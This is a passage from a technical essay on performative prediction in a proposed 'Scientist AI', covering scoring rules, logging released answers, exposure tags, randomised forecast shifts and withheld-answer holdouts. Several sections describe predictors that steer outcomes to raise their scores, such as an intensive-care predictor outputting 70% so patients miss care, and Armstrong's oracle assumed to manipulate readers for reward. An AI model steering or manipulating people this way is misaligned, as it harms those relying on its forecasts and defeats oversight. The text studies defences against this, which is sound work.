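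The goal in these experiments came from asking for winning moves or keeping only winning games. Retraining on all of a model's actions, good and bad, would not by itself have given it a goal. A Scientist AI that adds every month's data to its dataset has no equivalent of a win to ask for or select.

A careless data-cleaning rule could reward steering. Suppose the agency in region B publishes forecasts of 0 and 1 equally often, and developers discard every month in which the forecast was wrong. A forecast of 0 comes true in 90% of months and a forecast of 1 in 70%, so zeros make up 56% of the remaining records. If each new version published zeros and ones in the same proportions as its filtered records, and developers repeated the filtering, zeros would make up 92% of the records after ten rounds. The filtered records would also contain only correct forecasts, so they would fit the echo rule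 perfectly.

The rule about training signals does not cover such a filter, because the filter changes the dataset, not the loss. Bengio and colleagues separately require the dataset to serve only as evidence, which here would mean keeping the failed forecasts.

### Scoring rules and score-seeking predictors

A predictor that sought a high score would have a reason to steer outcomes under almost any ordinary scoring method. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* examines an expert who knows how each possible report would affect the outcome and picks the one with the highest expected score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, only the honest report has the highest expected score if reports don't affect the outcome. If they do, there are cases for every such rule in which the only self-consistent report, meaning the only one that matches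 the probabilities it would produce, does not have the highest expected score.

These cases are not rare exceptions. If nature draws the response to reports at random from a broad class of smooth possibilities, the best report is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at the edge of the allowed range. For squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most

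strength of the response × distance of the report from one half

The wholesalers from the earlier example reach this limit exactly. Their response has a strength of 0.5 and the optimal forecast is 0.425, so the limit is 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375. Shortages then occur in 38.75% of months, which is 3.75 percentage points below the forecast.

For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap as small as desired if the response has a known maximum strength. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this in general. But in the same paper, repeated retraining and repeated gradient steps lead to reports that are self-consistent or nearly so, as in region B. Changing the scoring rule is therefore a weaker safeguard than using a training method that doesn't search for the highest score after release.

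Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor could come to seek such a score even if developers never train it to influence outcomes:

- The model searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the highest expected score.
- Some pressure other than gradient descent selects between models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
- A model trained only on historical data generalizes badly once its predictions can affect outcomes.
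- Developers build powerful models by some method that doesn't use gradients.

The Scientist AI's training rules address the first and last of these most directly, although a scaffold that chose among self-consistent answers by expected accuracy would reintroduce the search. Competition between suppliers is outside the developers' control. Bad generalization can arise without any signal about consequences, so banning such signals cannot rule it out.

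Bengio and colleagues argue that this last danger is unlikely, because a Predictor would have to make many errors that all served the same plan to cause a serious harm that the scaffold is checking for. In their illustration, 10,000 independent errors that each have a 1% chance would all occur with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, though their theorem does not assume independence.

This argument explicitly concerns harms that need coordination, so it is convincing for elaborate plots but much less so for the kind of steering in region B. That steering would require only a habit of making forecasts too extreme, which one setting could produce across thousands of questions. The training loss protects better against such a habit, because forecasts that are too extreme would also fit the old records badly.

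An example from Hudson shows how much harm score-seeking could do. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without that care and 20% with it. No prediction matches the risk that results from it, so ordinary retraining moves the prediction back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximized its score would output exactly 70%, so the patient would not get the extra care and would have a 90% risk of dying. Asking for the risk under each treatment doesn't fix this, because the predictor could overstate the risk for patients who get extra care, steering doctors away from the less predictable option.

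Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other. Each predictor reports the risk under every available action. Once people act, its score is its accuracy for the action taken minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering people toward a more predictable action, because doing so raises the others' accuracy too. Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all the predictors know the true probabilities.

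He tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Predictors credited for influencing the decision became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. In another experiment, he began with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions removed more of the steering than removing the credit for influence did. A habit of steering could therefore partly survive a later training run that didn't reward it, if developers carried weights from one version to the next.

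The same method could make it safer to compare Predictor versions. Developers could ask both versions about region B instead of trying each in a different region. Each version would estimate the risk if the agency publishes 0.25, if it publishes 0.05 and if it publishes nothing. Developers would then score the estimate that matches what the agency did. Version 2 would lose the advantage it gained by making its own outcomes easier to predict.

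## Recording answers and tagging the data they touched

Developers need a record of the action an agency took, both to score two Predictor versions on that action and to estimate how much a forecast changed an outcome. Keeping this record takes little effort, so it is the obvious first remedy for feedback. But if the log contains a forecast of 0.25 for region B every month, developers can't learn from it what effect a different forecast would have had.

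### What a log should hold

For each released answer, a useful log records the exact question and its context, the number released, the Predictor version, the time, the recipients and what they did next. It should also record the number the Predictor computed before the scaffold adjusted or withheld it. If the agency ever changes answers at random, the log should also include the probability of each change so that analysts can account for some cases being more likely than others to get a particular number.

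The answers can enter the training data as facts. Contextualization counts the output of executed code as fact, and the scaffold is code, so it is a fact that the system released 0.25 for region B on 1 March, whether or not 0.25 was a good estimate. In the formal framework, Bengio and colleagues already represent a released answer as a row of yes-or-no variables, one for each binary digit, plus one that indicates whether the scaffold withheld the answer. A log would supply these variables' values for every earlier Predictor.

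Records of what the recipients did are easier to misuse. In region B, a higher forecast raises the risk only because it leads pharmacies to stock up. If analysts fit a model that takes both the forecast and the pharmacies' orders as inputs, the model would give the forecast an effect of zero, because the forecast makes no further difference among months with the same orders. The orders help to explain how the forecast affects the risk, but a model that estimates the forecast's total effect has to leave them out.

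### Why the answer needs a variable of its own

A model trained only on regions and outcomes mixes together how often the old Predictor released each forecast and how often shortages followed it. The first changes as soon as a new version goes into use. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) showed that when forecasts have a linear effect, ignoring this change adds squared error that grows with the square of the effect's strength and the square of the distance between the old and new forecasts. If the agency replaced region B's settled forecast of 0.25 with 0.10, a model that knew only the region would still predict shortages in 25% of months. The true rate would be 16%, and the nine-point error is the effect's strength, 0.6, times the 15-point change in the forecast.

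Adding the released forecast as an input makes it possible to learn the forecast's effect separately, but doesn't guarantee it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that when the forecast is a fixed function of the other inputs, its effect can't be separated from theirs, however much data there is, unless something else is known about the functions involved. The two settled regions were an example, since each always had the same forecast.

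Their experiments show that a log without variation can even make predictions worse. They took census data on income, simulated outcomes that depended partly on a model's predictions, and trained a second model on 200,000 of these records. They tested it on outcomes influenced by a very different set of predictions. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the census data, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, much like the echo rule. Its error was large even when the predictions had no influence. A model trained without the predictions did better.

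### Three ways to recover the effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which a log is enough. In the simplest, the released predictions include some randomness, so cases that are otherwise alike receive different predictions, which gives analysts the variation they need. Some systems already have this randomness, for instance because they add noise to protect people's privacy.

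The effect can also show up when the forecast depends on its inputs in a more complicated way than the outcome does. Suppose x measures supply trouble on a scale from 0 to 1, and the old Predictor's forecast had an unnecessary curve in it:

shortage probability = 0.05 + 0.10x + 0.60q, where q = 0.10 + 0.20x²

The shortage rate then contains a 0.12x² term. If analysts know that supply trouble affects the shortage rate linearly, this term can only come from the forecast, and dividing 0.12 by 0.20 gives the forecast's effect, 0.6.

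Repeated retraining destroys this evidence, because the forecast under the same rule settles to the straight line 0.125 + 0.25x and the curve disappears. Analysts would have to use records from the early rounds, when the forecasts' errors were still informative.

Rounding the published forecasts is another way to measure their effect on shortages, and it still works after the model is retrained. If the agency rounds to the nearest ten points, a region with a computed risk of 24.9% gets a forecast of 0.2 and one with 25.1% gets 0.3, although their supplies are almost identical. If shortages were six points more common in regions just above the boundary than in those just below it, that would again imply an effect of 0.6. This estimate requires many regions close to the boundary, and it applies to regions far from it only if the forecast has the same effect everywhere. Rounding would also give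 region B two stable forecasts, because publishing 0.2 leads to shortages in 22% of months, which rounds to 0.2, and publishing 0.3 leads to shortages in 28%, which rounds to 0.3.

In the simulations, each of the three conditions reduced the second model's error to that of a model trained directly on the new situation, and even a small amount of noise was enough. In a test with neural networks, a network with three hidden units generated the outcome, and logging the predictions began to help clearly once the deployed network had more than three hidden units. These results come from simulated effects and large samples, whereas an agency with 60 yes-or-no outcomes per region has much less data.

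### A randomised shift in region B

Suppose the agency tosses a coin each month and publishes 0.30 for region B after heads and 0.20 after tails. Shortages then follow in 28% and 22% of months respectively, so the slope is

(0.28 − 0.22) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.6

The region-only rule predicts no difference between the two groups, and the echo rule predicts a difference of ten points.

An 80% chance of detecting the six-point difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 810 months of data in each group. Collecting that much would take 135 years with one medicine in one region, or about 16 months with 100 medicines that respond in the same way and run short independently.

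Even then, the agency would know only that its forecasts have some effect. The slope's 95% margin of error would be about 0.42, so the confidence interval would exclude zero but not the echo rule's slope of 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 14,300 cases per group. Larger shifts require far fewer cases, and doubling the shift to ten points would reduce the number from 810 per group to about 200.

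A straight line through the two results gives 10% at a forecast of zero, but region B's no-release rate is 15%. Comparing published numbers with each other cannot measure the no-release rate.

Small shifts in a forecast can also fail to reveal an effect. In the smoother panic-buying example, shortages occur in 80% of months for any forecast above 70%. If the forecast had settled at 80%, moving it by five points would not change how often shortages occurred, and the agency might conclude that its forecasts were harmless. But a forecast of 20% would have reduced shortages to 20% of months. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a guarantee for random predictions, but it covers only forecasts that the randomised system could have released.

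An agency could vary the forecast between places as well as between months. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, suggest running slightly altered versions of a policy, such as different prices in different local markets, to estimate how the next retrained version depends on the current one. They use this estimate to calculate margins of error for a model retrained on data that its own predictions have affected. Chance errors from earlier rounds carry forward, so an ordinary margin is too narrow. With 60 months per round in region B, the standard error from a single round is 5.6 percentage points, but after many rounds it grows to about 7.0. The method needs one altered version for every parameter, which is easy when the only parameter is a published number but infeasible for all the weights of a neural network.

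### Is it honest to release a shifted answer?

The agency in this trial would publish 0.30 or 0.20 when its Predictor's estimate was 0.25. In region B the published number would be off by only two points, because the outcome moves toward it. Where a higher forecast makes the outcome less likely, the error would be larger than the shift. For example, the wholesalers' forecast settles at 0.40, and publishing 0.45 instead would lead to shortages in 37.5% of months, 7.5 points below the published forecast.

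The Predictor would remain honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because its own estimate would still depend only on the prior and the data, but users would see the published number instead. A scaffold that strictly enforced self-consistency would reject both shifted forecasts, so the trial would need an explicit exception.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list reasons an organization might refuse to randomise, including harm to other people, the welfare of its users and the value of its service. A lender that randomised its credit predictions would in effect assign interest rates by chance. They say regulation currently prevents this.

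The agency could remove much of the dishonesty by stating that each figure includes a random adjustment of five points up or down. Pharmacies might then give the figure less attention, in which case the trial would measure their response to an openly noisy forecast rather than an ordinary one. Rounding is easier to defend, because readers can see that a figure is rounded and work out the largest possible error.

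The scaffold can randomise without saying anything false in one case, when several answers are self-consistent, as in the random-walk example. It could choose among them at random, and each would still be correct. It would have to start early, before the records made one answer look like the only consistent one. Randomising would be unacceptable in the panic-buying case, where choosing the higher forecast would leave patients without medicine.

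### Toy cases of performative prediction

The toy cases that Bengio and colleagues propose would be much faster to run than trials in region B. A developer could write a program that reads a published probability, tosses a coin weighted by that number and reports the result. A computer could run the 1,620 trials almost instantly. Nobody would be misled, and the results would count as facts because they came from executed code.

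Different programs could produce outcomes that rise with the answer, fall as it rises, jump when it crosses a threshold, or don't depend on it. The developer would have to set the answers at random, because if the Predictor chose them using information about the coin, the toy data would have the same confounding as the real data.

Such cases would not show how strongly pharmacies respond, and a network trained on them might guess badly. If most of the programs had a slope near 1, a network with no evidence about pharmacies might assume that they do too, which is the echo rule again. An exact reasoner could treat a coin program as weak evidence about a medicine market, but an approximate network may generalize more crudely. Developers could choose slopes similar to those in real markets, but they would need real trials to measure them.

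### Marking where a claim came from

A log describes the answers, but records that the answers may have influenced also need to be tagged. Contextualization partly meets this need. It already attaches a source, a venue and a time to every claim, so it could store an old answer as "Scientist AI, version 1, gave a probability of 0.70 on 3 May". A later Predictor could then treat the number as a claim from a fallible source.

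Text that repeats the answer is harder to handle. In the earlier rash example, the second Predictor treated three reports of the first one's answer as independent evidence. Recording each report's source would prevent this. The metadata that Bengio and colleagues list doesn't include what a source relied on, so developers would have to add it.

Current models differ widely in how well they could do this job. *LaunderBench* (2026) tested 12 models from four families on chains of sources. Among other tasks, the models had to label each source by type. Some read the chains perfectly. Others labeled relayed reports as first-hand testimony, the same mistake as in the rash example. Small open models tended to make the opposite mistake, labeling almost everything as hearsay. A cheap model may therefore be a poor choice for contextualizing billions of documents, even if it follows instructions well.

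A labelling model cannot identify a source that the text gives no sign of. A journalist might read the forecast and write "doctors increasingly suspect a link" without mentioning it. Software that recognises machine-written text wouldn't help, because a person wrote the sentence. Even where such software works, knowing that a machine wrote the text may not show whether it is suitable for training. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) examined how well detectors recognise generated text about financial risk, including after rewriting. It then compared a detector-based rule for choosing training examples with another rule over three rounds of retraining. The comparison did not show that choosing by source was better.

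### Using exposure tags

An exposure tag indicates whether a released answer could have influenced a record. The shortage records from before the first forecast get the tag "unexposed", and later ones from region B get "exposed", ideally with the forecast attached. Records that nobody has checked should get "unknown".

Developers can use the tag in several ways. Suppose region B has five years of records from before forecasts began and five from after the forecasts settled at 0.25.

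| Treatment of the exposed months | Estimated risk in region B |
|---|---|
| Ignore the tag | 20% |
| Give them half weight | 18% |
| Exclude them | 15% |
| Condition on the tag | 25% with a forecast, 15% without |

The first two estimates are wrong for both situations. Reducing the weight of exposed records slows the drift, but the result still mixes two different rates. Reweighting also conflicts with the Scientist AI's training target, because Bayes' rule does not discount a true record because of what caused it. Conditioning does not change the target, since it only adds information to each record.

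Conditioning on the tag still can't separate the forecasts' effect from growing demand, because the tag coincides with the date. A yes-or-no tag also gives no information about the slope, so the forecast number should be recorded with it.

### A cutoff at first deployment

The simplest way to exclude affected data is to use a cutoff date. If developers trained every future Predictor only on records from before the first one was released, no answer could have influenced the data. They would not have to judge individual records, and the cutoff would also exclude news reports that repeat old answers.

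But a Predictor with a fixed cutoff goes out of date. When a new factory improves region B's supply, the risk without a forecast falls from 15% to 9%, but a Predictor with no information about the factory would keep answering 15%. It would also have no information about medicines introduced after the cutoff. In the hospital-admission simulation described earlier, leaving a model unchanged for six years lowered its average ranking accuracy by less than two points. That loss is small compared with some of the simulated losses from retraining on altered outcomes, but hospital admissions may change more slowly than many things people would ask a Scientist AI about.

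A cutoff can vary by subject, since a forecast about medicine shortages gives developers no reason to discard later measurements of distant galaxies. Within a subject, they could keep new records of causes that the forecasts don't affect, such as a fire at a factory, and exclude only records of the shortages. The Predictor would then combine new reports of fires with its older knowledge of how fires lead to shortages. This fits the design's assumption that causal mechanisms stay the same, but it fails if the supply chain has changed.

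### Bias from leaving records out

Excluding exposed records also skews the remaining data when the agency chooses which medicines to forecast. Suppose that, without a forecast, the half of medicines with fragile supplies run short in 25% of months and the other half in 5%, for an average of 15%. The agency publishes forecasts for fragile medicines in 90% of months and for the others in 10%. After developers exclude the exposed months, only a tenth of the remaining records concern fragile medicines, and the shortage rate across all remaining records is 7%.

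A Predictor with data on which medicines were fragile could correct for this. Analysts could too, if their log recorded the probability of publication. They would count each remaining fragile month nine times as heavily as each of the others, which restores the 15%. Neither correction works if officials decided on unrecorded hunches, or if they always published for some medicines and so left no unexposed months for them.

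### Influence that the tags miss

A pharmacist who never received the forecast may hear about it from one who did. If that happens often, data from months tagged "unexposed" will include part of the forecast's effect. Suppose hearsay produces half the response that direct publication would. A region's shortage rate without an official forecast would then be 20% instead of 15%, and comparing it with the exposed months would show an effect of five points instead of the true ten.

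Randomised shifts have the same problem. Suppose pharmacies respond to the average of their own region's forecast and a neighbour's, and the agency shifts the two independently. The slope measured in the trial would be 0.3, because changing one region's forecast moves the average by only half that change. If the agency later raised both forecasts together by the same amount, the slope would be 0.6.

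For their results, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a prediction about one person does not affect anyone else. They acknowledge that spillovers change what an estimate means, and report preliminary evidence that models trained on the data can learn some spillover patterns. They also assume that predictions leave the input data unchanged. That assumption fails in Region B once a later Predictor uses pharmacy stock levels as an input.

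Assigning forecasts to large, separate areas would reduce leakage between them. A log of recipients would help detect the leakage that remains, but people rarely record the conversations in which they pass forecasts on, and a forecast shown on national television leaves no unexposed neighbours for comparison.

### Do networks learn to use tags?

A tag is useful only if the network learns what it implies. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using random strings of letters as tags. They fine-tuned a language model on definitions of made-up aliases for famous people. One string introduced definitions that agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and another introduced definitions that contradicted them. They then trained the model on new tagged definitions without any related questions and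 answers. Its answers about the new aliases matched the definitions more often when the definitions had the string that had introduced the reliable ones.

The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was greater in larger models. It disappeared when the strings had no relation to reliability. When each string indicated reliability correctly 95% of the time, the string influenced the model more than the evidence did, and the model relied more on false definitions with the good string than on true ones with the bad string. In one test, the model relied more on a string it had never seen than on the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. They used only toy datasets.

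These strings marked whether a statement was reliable, but an exposure tag does not, because the shortage records are accurate with or without a forecast. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a network can learn what an arbitrary mark implies if the mark makes a difference elsewhere in the data.

In larger experiments on ordinary training text, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then matched one trained in the usual way on 50% more text. Scrambled domain names also worked, so the model was mainly using them to group documents by source.

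The address also changed how the finished model answered. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense with the name of a trivia website in front of the question, and 53.6% with the name of an anonymous message board. This is encouraging for exposure tags, since a user could ask for the risk in an unexposed month by adding the tag. But the correct answers to the test did not depend on the website, so a tag could also change answers that it shouldn't. A Predictor should change its answer with the tag only where exposure affects the outcome.

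Gao and colleagues used untagged text for the final 10% of training because models trained only on text with an address did badly without one. On one set of science questions, those models had an accuracy of 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for models given ordinary training. A Predictor trained entirely on tagged records might fail in the same way when a user forgets to specify exposure, so the scaffold should add the tag to every question.

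The amount of detail in a tag may matter. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a fine-grained quality score helped but coarse labels did not. Both papers measured how fast a model learned, not whether it used the label correctly, and *Beyond URLs* found that even coarse labels improved the model's internal representation of topics. Still, this is another reason to attach the forecast and date instead of just "exposed".

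A network could also learn to report the tags of the data its answer came from. *DebugLM* (2026) trains language models to do this on request. It uses one tag per data source because tagging every record separately would need too much computing power. Exposed shortage records could be one source. A developer could then check whether the Predictor's 15% for an unexposed month came from unexposed records.

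Evidence from a language model suggests that marks alone are not enough. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a large language model on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false claim they wanted it to believe. Every document began with the same marker, which kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The model still came to believe many of the claims, used them in other tasks and defended them in debate. Warning it that its recent training had contained something false reduced its belief only slightly. Its belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, was much less robust.

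The marker did not indicate that the documents were false, so the experiment did not test reliability tags. It does show that marking text is not enough to keep its content out of a model's beliefs. A false link between a medicine and a rash is also closer to the plausible claims that the model accepted than to a new law of gravity. None of these experiments tested contextualization, which would give a Scientist AI further protection.

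### Detecting influence without a log

An agency that inherits an old system may have no record of the system's answers. It can still look for a change in outcomes after the first release, but ordinary methods for detecting changes in data cannot distinguish a change caused by a forecast from one caused by a bad flu season.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes CheckerBoard, a test for whether a model's predictions influence which cases arrive next. The test temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. All cases on one side of a dividing line get one prediction, those on the other side get the opposite, and the two sides swap after a set number of cases. If predictions influence which cases arrive next, the mix of cases should change with the pattern. Changes from other causes are unlikely to coincide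 with the swaps.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested CheckerBoard on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. When predictions discouraged similar cases, CheckerBoard detected the influence in 4% of runs at the weakest strength, 50% at ten times that strength and 100% at a hundred times. Across all their experiments, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs where predictions had no influence. A standard detector called ADWIN was better at detecting most changes caused by a model, but it also reacts to changes with other causes. Another detector, which checks for an increase in a model's errors, never detected the influence, because feedback can make a model look more accurate.

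CheckerBoard doesn't need a log of past predictions because it sets the predictions itself, but this means deliberately giving some people wrong predictions. It also works best before a model has settled. Detection became noticeably worse when a quarter of the cases went to a model that was already pushing the data stream toward a stable state.

The test would need changes before it could be used in region B, where forecasts change how often shortages occur, not which cases arrive. Rare events are also a difficulty, because CheckerBoard failed at every strength on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Some of the harms a scaffold is meant to prevent would be even rarer.

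## Withholding some answers to keep outcomes unaffected

Randomly shifted forecasts can't show how often region B's medicine would run short if the agency published nothing. Only months without a forecast can show that directly. An agency that publishes every month has to create such months on purpose, which it can do with a holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases in which it withholds the answer.

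A Scientist AI's scaffold could run a holdout with few changes. It already returns "no prediction" when an answer looks dangerous, so it could do the same for queries chosen at random. The log would need to record whether each answer was withheld at random or because it looked dangerous, since the dangerous cases aren't typical of the rest.

AI safety researchers and medical statisticians separately proposed withholding some answers. The safety researchers wanted a system to gain nothing by manipulating its readers, and the statisticians wanted risk scores to stay accurate when hospitals update them.

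### Training on answers that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, made the worst-case assumption that such a system is arbitrarily intelligent, seeks reward and will manipulate people if that increases its reward. Their counterfactual oracle would handle a question about region B as follows.

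1. The agency asks how likely a shortage is next month, and the oracle gives a number.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the number. The chance of hiding it is small.
3. If the number stays visible, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If the draw hides the number, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until the month is over, checks whether the medicine ran short, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

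The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule such as minus the squared error. The answer affects the reward only in hidden cases, and in those cases it can't affect the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected outcome when nobody reads the answer, which is 0.15 in region B. A number that sent pharmacies rushing to stock up would earn nothing, because the months in which pharmacies see the number always pay zero.

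In the earlier panic-buying case, developers who scored forecasts after publication would choose the self-consistent 95% forecast over the 40% forecast. If they instead score only hidden forecasts, and patients don't stockpile when they hear nothing, the 40% forecast has the lower average squared error, 0.24 against 0.54.

This protection depends on the automatic check. If the oracle could manipulate the check, or if somebody could read the hidden answers, the oracle could again improve its score by influencing outcomes. The system must also be able to measure the outcome without anyone acting on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden.

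One test of the method used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the prediction was hidden, the companies made between 0 and 25 units of profit. When it was public, each company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from hidden cases, and its error on them fell to zero, but its public predictions stayed too low. For the company in the example, only a public prediction of 10.5 would have been correct.

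A Scientist AI doesn't seek reward, but the method doesn't require it to. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that the method also works for a plain sequence predictor with no reward function. A Predictor would similarly learn from months in which the scaffold withheld the answer, and would answer questions assuming that the scaffold will withhold the answer again.

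*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the system's internal planning model, so real users don't go without them. But the planning model must then already contain the right no-release rate, which region B's recent records don't provide.

### Choosing the size of a medical holdout

Refitting a risk score to patients whose treatment it influenced biases the new score, which gives hospitals a reason to withhold some predictions. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, proposed giving a random group of patients ordinary care without a score and fitting the next score to that group alone.

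A small holdout produces an inaccurate score, while a large one leaves many patients without the score's help. Let N be the total number of patients and n the number in the holdout. The total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose doctor uses a score fitted to n holdout patients. The cost can be deaths, cases of a disease or money.

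The best size is where adding one more patient to the holdout no longer pays:

k₁ − k₂(n) = −k₂′(n)(N − n)

The left side is what that patient loses by going without the score, and the right side is what everyone outside the holdout gains from a slightly better score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that there is a single best holdout size under four conditions: k₁ doesn't depend on holdout size, more data always improves the score, each addition helps less than the one before, and the score is worse than ordinary care with too little data but better with enough.

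If the cost falls toward a floor c as c + a/n, the formula for the best size is simple:

n = √(aN / (k₁ − c))

A population four times as large then needs a holdout only twice as large, so the share of patients without a score falls by half. Analysts can estimate k₁ from patients treated without a score. To estimate k₂(n), they can fit scores to samples of different sizes and measure how quickly the error falls.

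The worked clinical example concerns pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin reduces the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors use a score called ASPRE to decide who should get it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assumed a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, which makes N about 400,000. They also assumed that the 10% of women with the highest assessed risk would get aspirin, and they measured harm by the number of pre-eclampsia cases.

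One estimation method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with 8,172 expected cases over five years. A more flexible method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The holdouts differ by about 3,000 women but only eight expected cases, because the number of cases changes little near its minimum. The researchers advise choosing a holdout that is somewhat too large rather than too small, since the number of cases can rise much faster below the best size than above it.

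These counts are rough. The original ASPRE data were unavailable, so the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more patients. The paper gives the case rate without a score as both 2.35% and 2.2%. Its formula also multiplies the risk of treated women by 0.37, the share of risk that aspirin removes, when the share that remains is 0.63. By the paper's printed figures, the women in the smaller holdout would have 17 to 32 more cases than if their doctors had used the score.

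Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that a hospital could not avoid this by learning from patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated, and a low score may have been one of them.

### The no-release rate in region B

The agency in region B wants to estimate the no-release rate of 0.15 to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. The usual formula for a proportion gives

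n = 1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.02² ≈ 1,225

withheld cases. With one medicine in one region, that would take 102 years of silence. With 100 medicines that have the same no-release rate and run short independently, withholding a tenth of the forecasts would take just over ten years, and withholding half would take about two.

Rare outcomes need far more cases. A margin of two percentage points is reasonable for a rate of 15% but too wide to be useful for a rate of 1%, where the range would run from 0% to 3%. The table therefore uses a margin of about 13% of each rate.

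| No-release rate | Margin, in percentage points | Withheld cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 | 1,225 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 21,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.013 | 215,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.0013 | 2,160,700 |

Each of these holdouts would contain roughly 200 occurrences of the outcome. If the outcome is a serious harm, the agency would have to let about 200 people or places suffer it without a forecast before it knew the rate this precisely.

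Setting only an upper limit on an outcome's rate takes fewer cases. If the outcome never occurs in n withheld cases, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so 3,000 cases without it would suggest a rate below 0.1%. But the rarest harms that a scaffold is supposed to prevent would still require too many cases. To put an upper limit of one in a million on a harm, the agency would need about three million withheld cases without a single occurrence.

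### What people in the holdout lose

Withholding a forecast can reduce shortages as well as increase them. In region B, publishing the forecast of 0.25 causes shortages, so withholding it for 1,225 months would lead to about 120 fewer shortages than publishing it for the same period. For the wholesalers' medicine, withholding the forecast raises the shortage rate from 40% to 60%. The agency would need 2,305 withheld cases to measure that 60% to within two percentage points, and patients would face about 460 extra shortages.

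An agency that has never run a holdout may not know which of these situations it is in. The scaffold's harm check would not protect patients, because it tests only whether releasing an answer is more dangerous than withholding it. A random holdout would need a check for whether withholding the answer is more dangerous. The agency might, for example, exempt medicines that have no substitute, but it would then learn nothing about their no-release rate.

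Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout can be the less ethical choice, because a holdout limits the harm to the people in it, while a biased score harms patients everywhere. Under their assumptions, a well-designed holdout makes total cost grow in proportion to N to the power of 2/3, where N is the population size. If a hospital never updates its score, or updates it using treated patients, total cost grows at least in proportion to N. They concede that if every patient must have a score, the hospital has to accept a worse score for everybody. A holdout is easier to defend for a condition such as tooth decay, where ordinary care often works well.

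That argument is about totals across patients, and it may not persuade a patient in the holdout. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines holdouts under the usual principles of medical ethics, which include autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. Justice matters here because the patients who go without the old score are not the ones who benefit from the new one. Drawing a fresh random holdout for each update would at least prevent the same people from going without a score every time.

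### Leaks into the holdout

A withheld forecast can still reach people by word of mouth and distort the measured no-release rate. The agency could reduce this distortion by withholding all forecasts in a whole region at once, but medicines in the same region tend to run short together. With 20 medicines per region and a correlation of 0.1 between their shortages, the agency would need 2.9 times as many cases, or about 3,550 instead of 1,225.

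After seeing many scores, a doctor may learn which patients the model rates as high-risk and treat similar patients in the holdout accordingly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to holdout patients. Another option is to give holdout patients a score based on expert opinion, without telling doctors which kind of score they are seeing. If doctors' habits have changed permanently, the researchers would count the change as part of ordinary care.

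Other forecasting systems are harder to exclude. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after one oracle's answer is hidden, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Suppose two agencies publish monthly forecasts for region B and each withholds 5% of them at random. When one agency withholds its forecast, the other still publishes 95% of the time, and both withhold in only one month in 400. They could share a random draw so that they withhold in the same months, but they would first have to know about each other and agree to cooperate.

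### Questions about the whole world

Some questions concern the whole world, so the agency can't publish the answer in one region and withhold it in another. If it asks whether the world will run short of a drug's active ingredient next year, a published answer can reach every manufacturer. The agency could withhold the answer in randomly chosen years, but that would give only one case a year, so collecting 1,225 cases would take 1,225 years.

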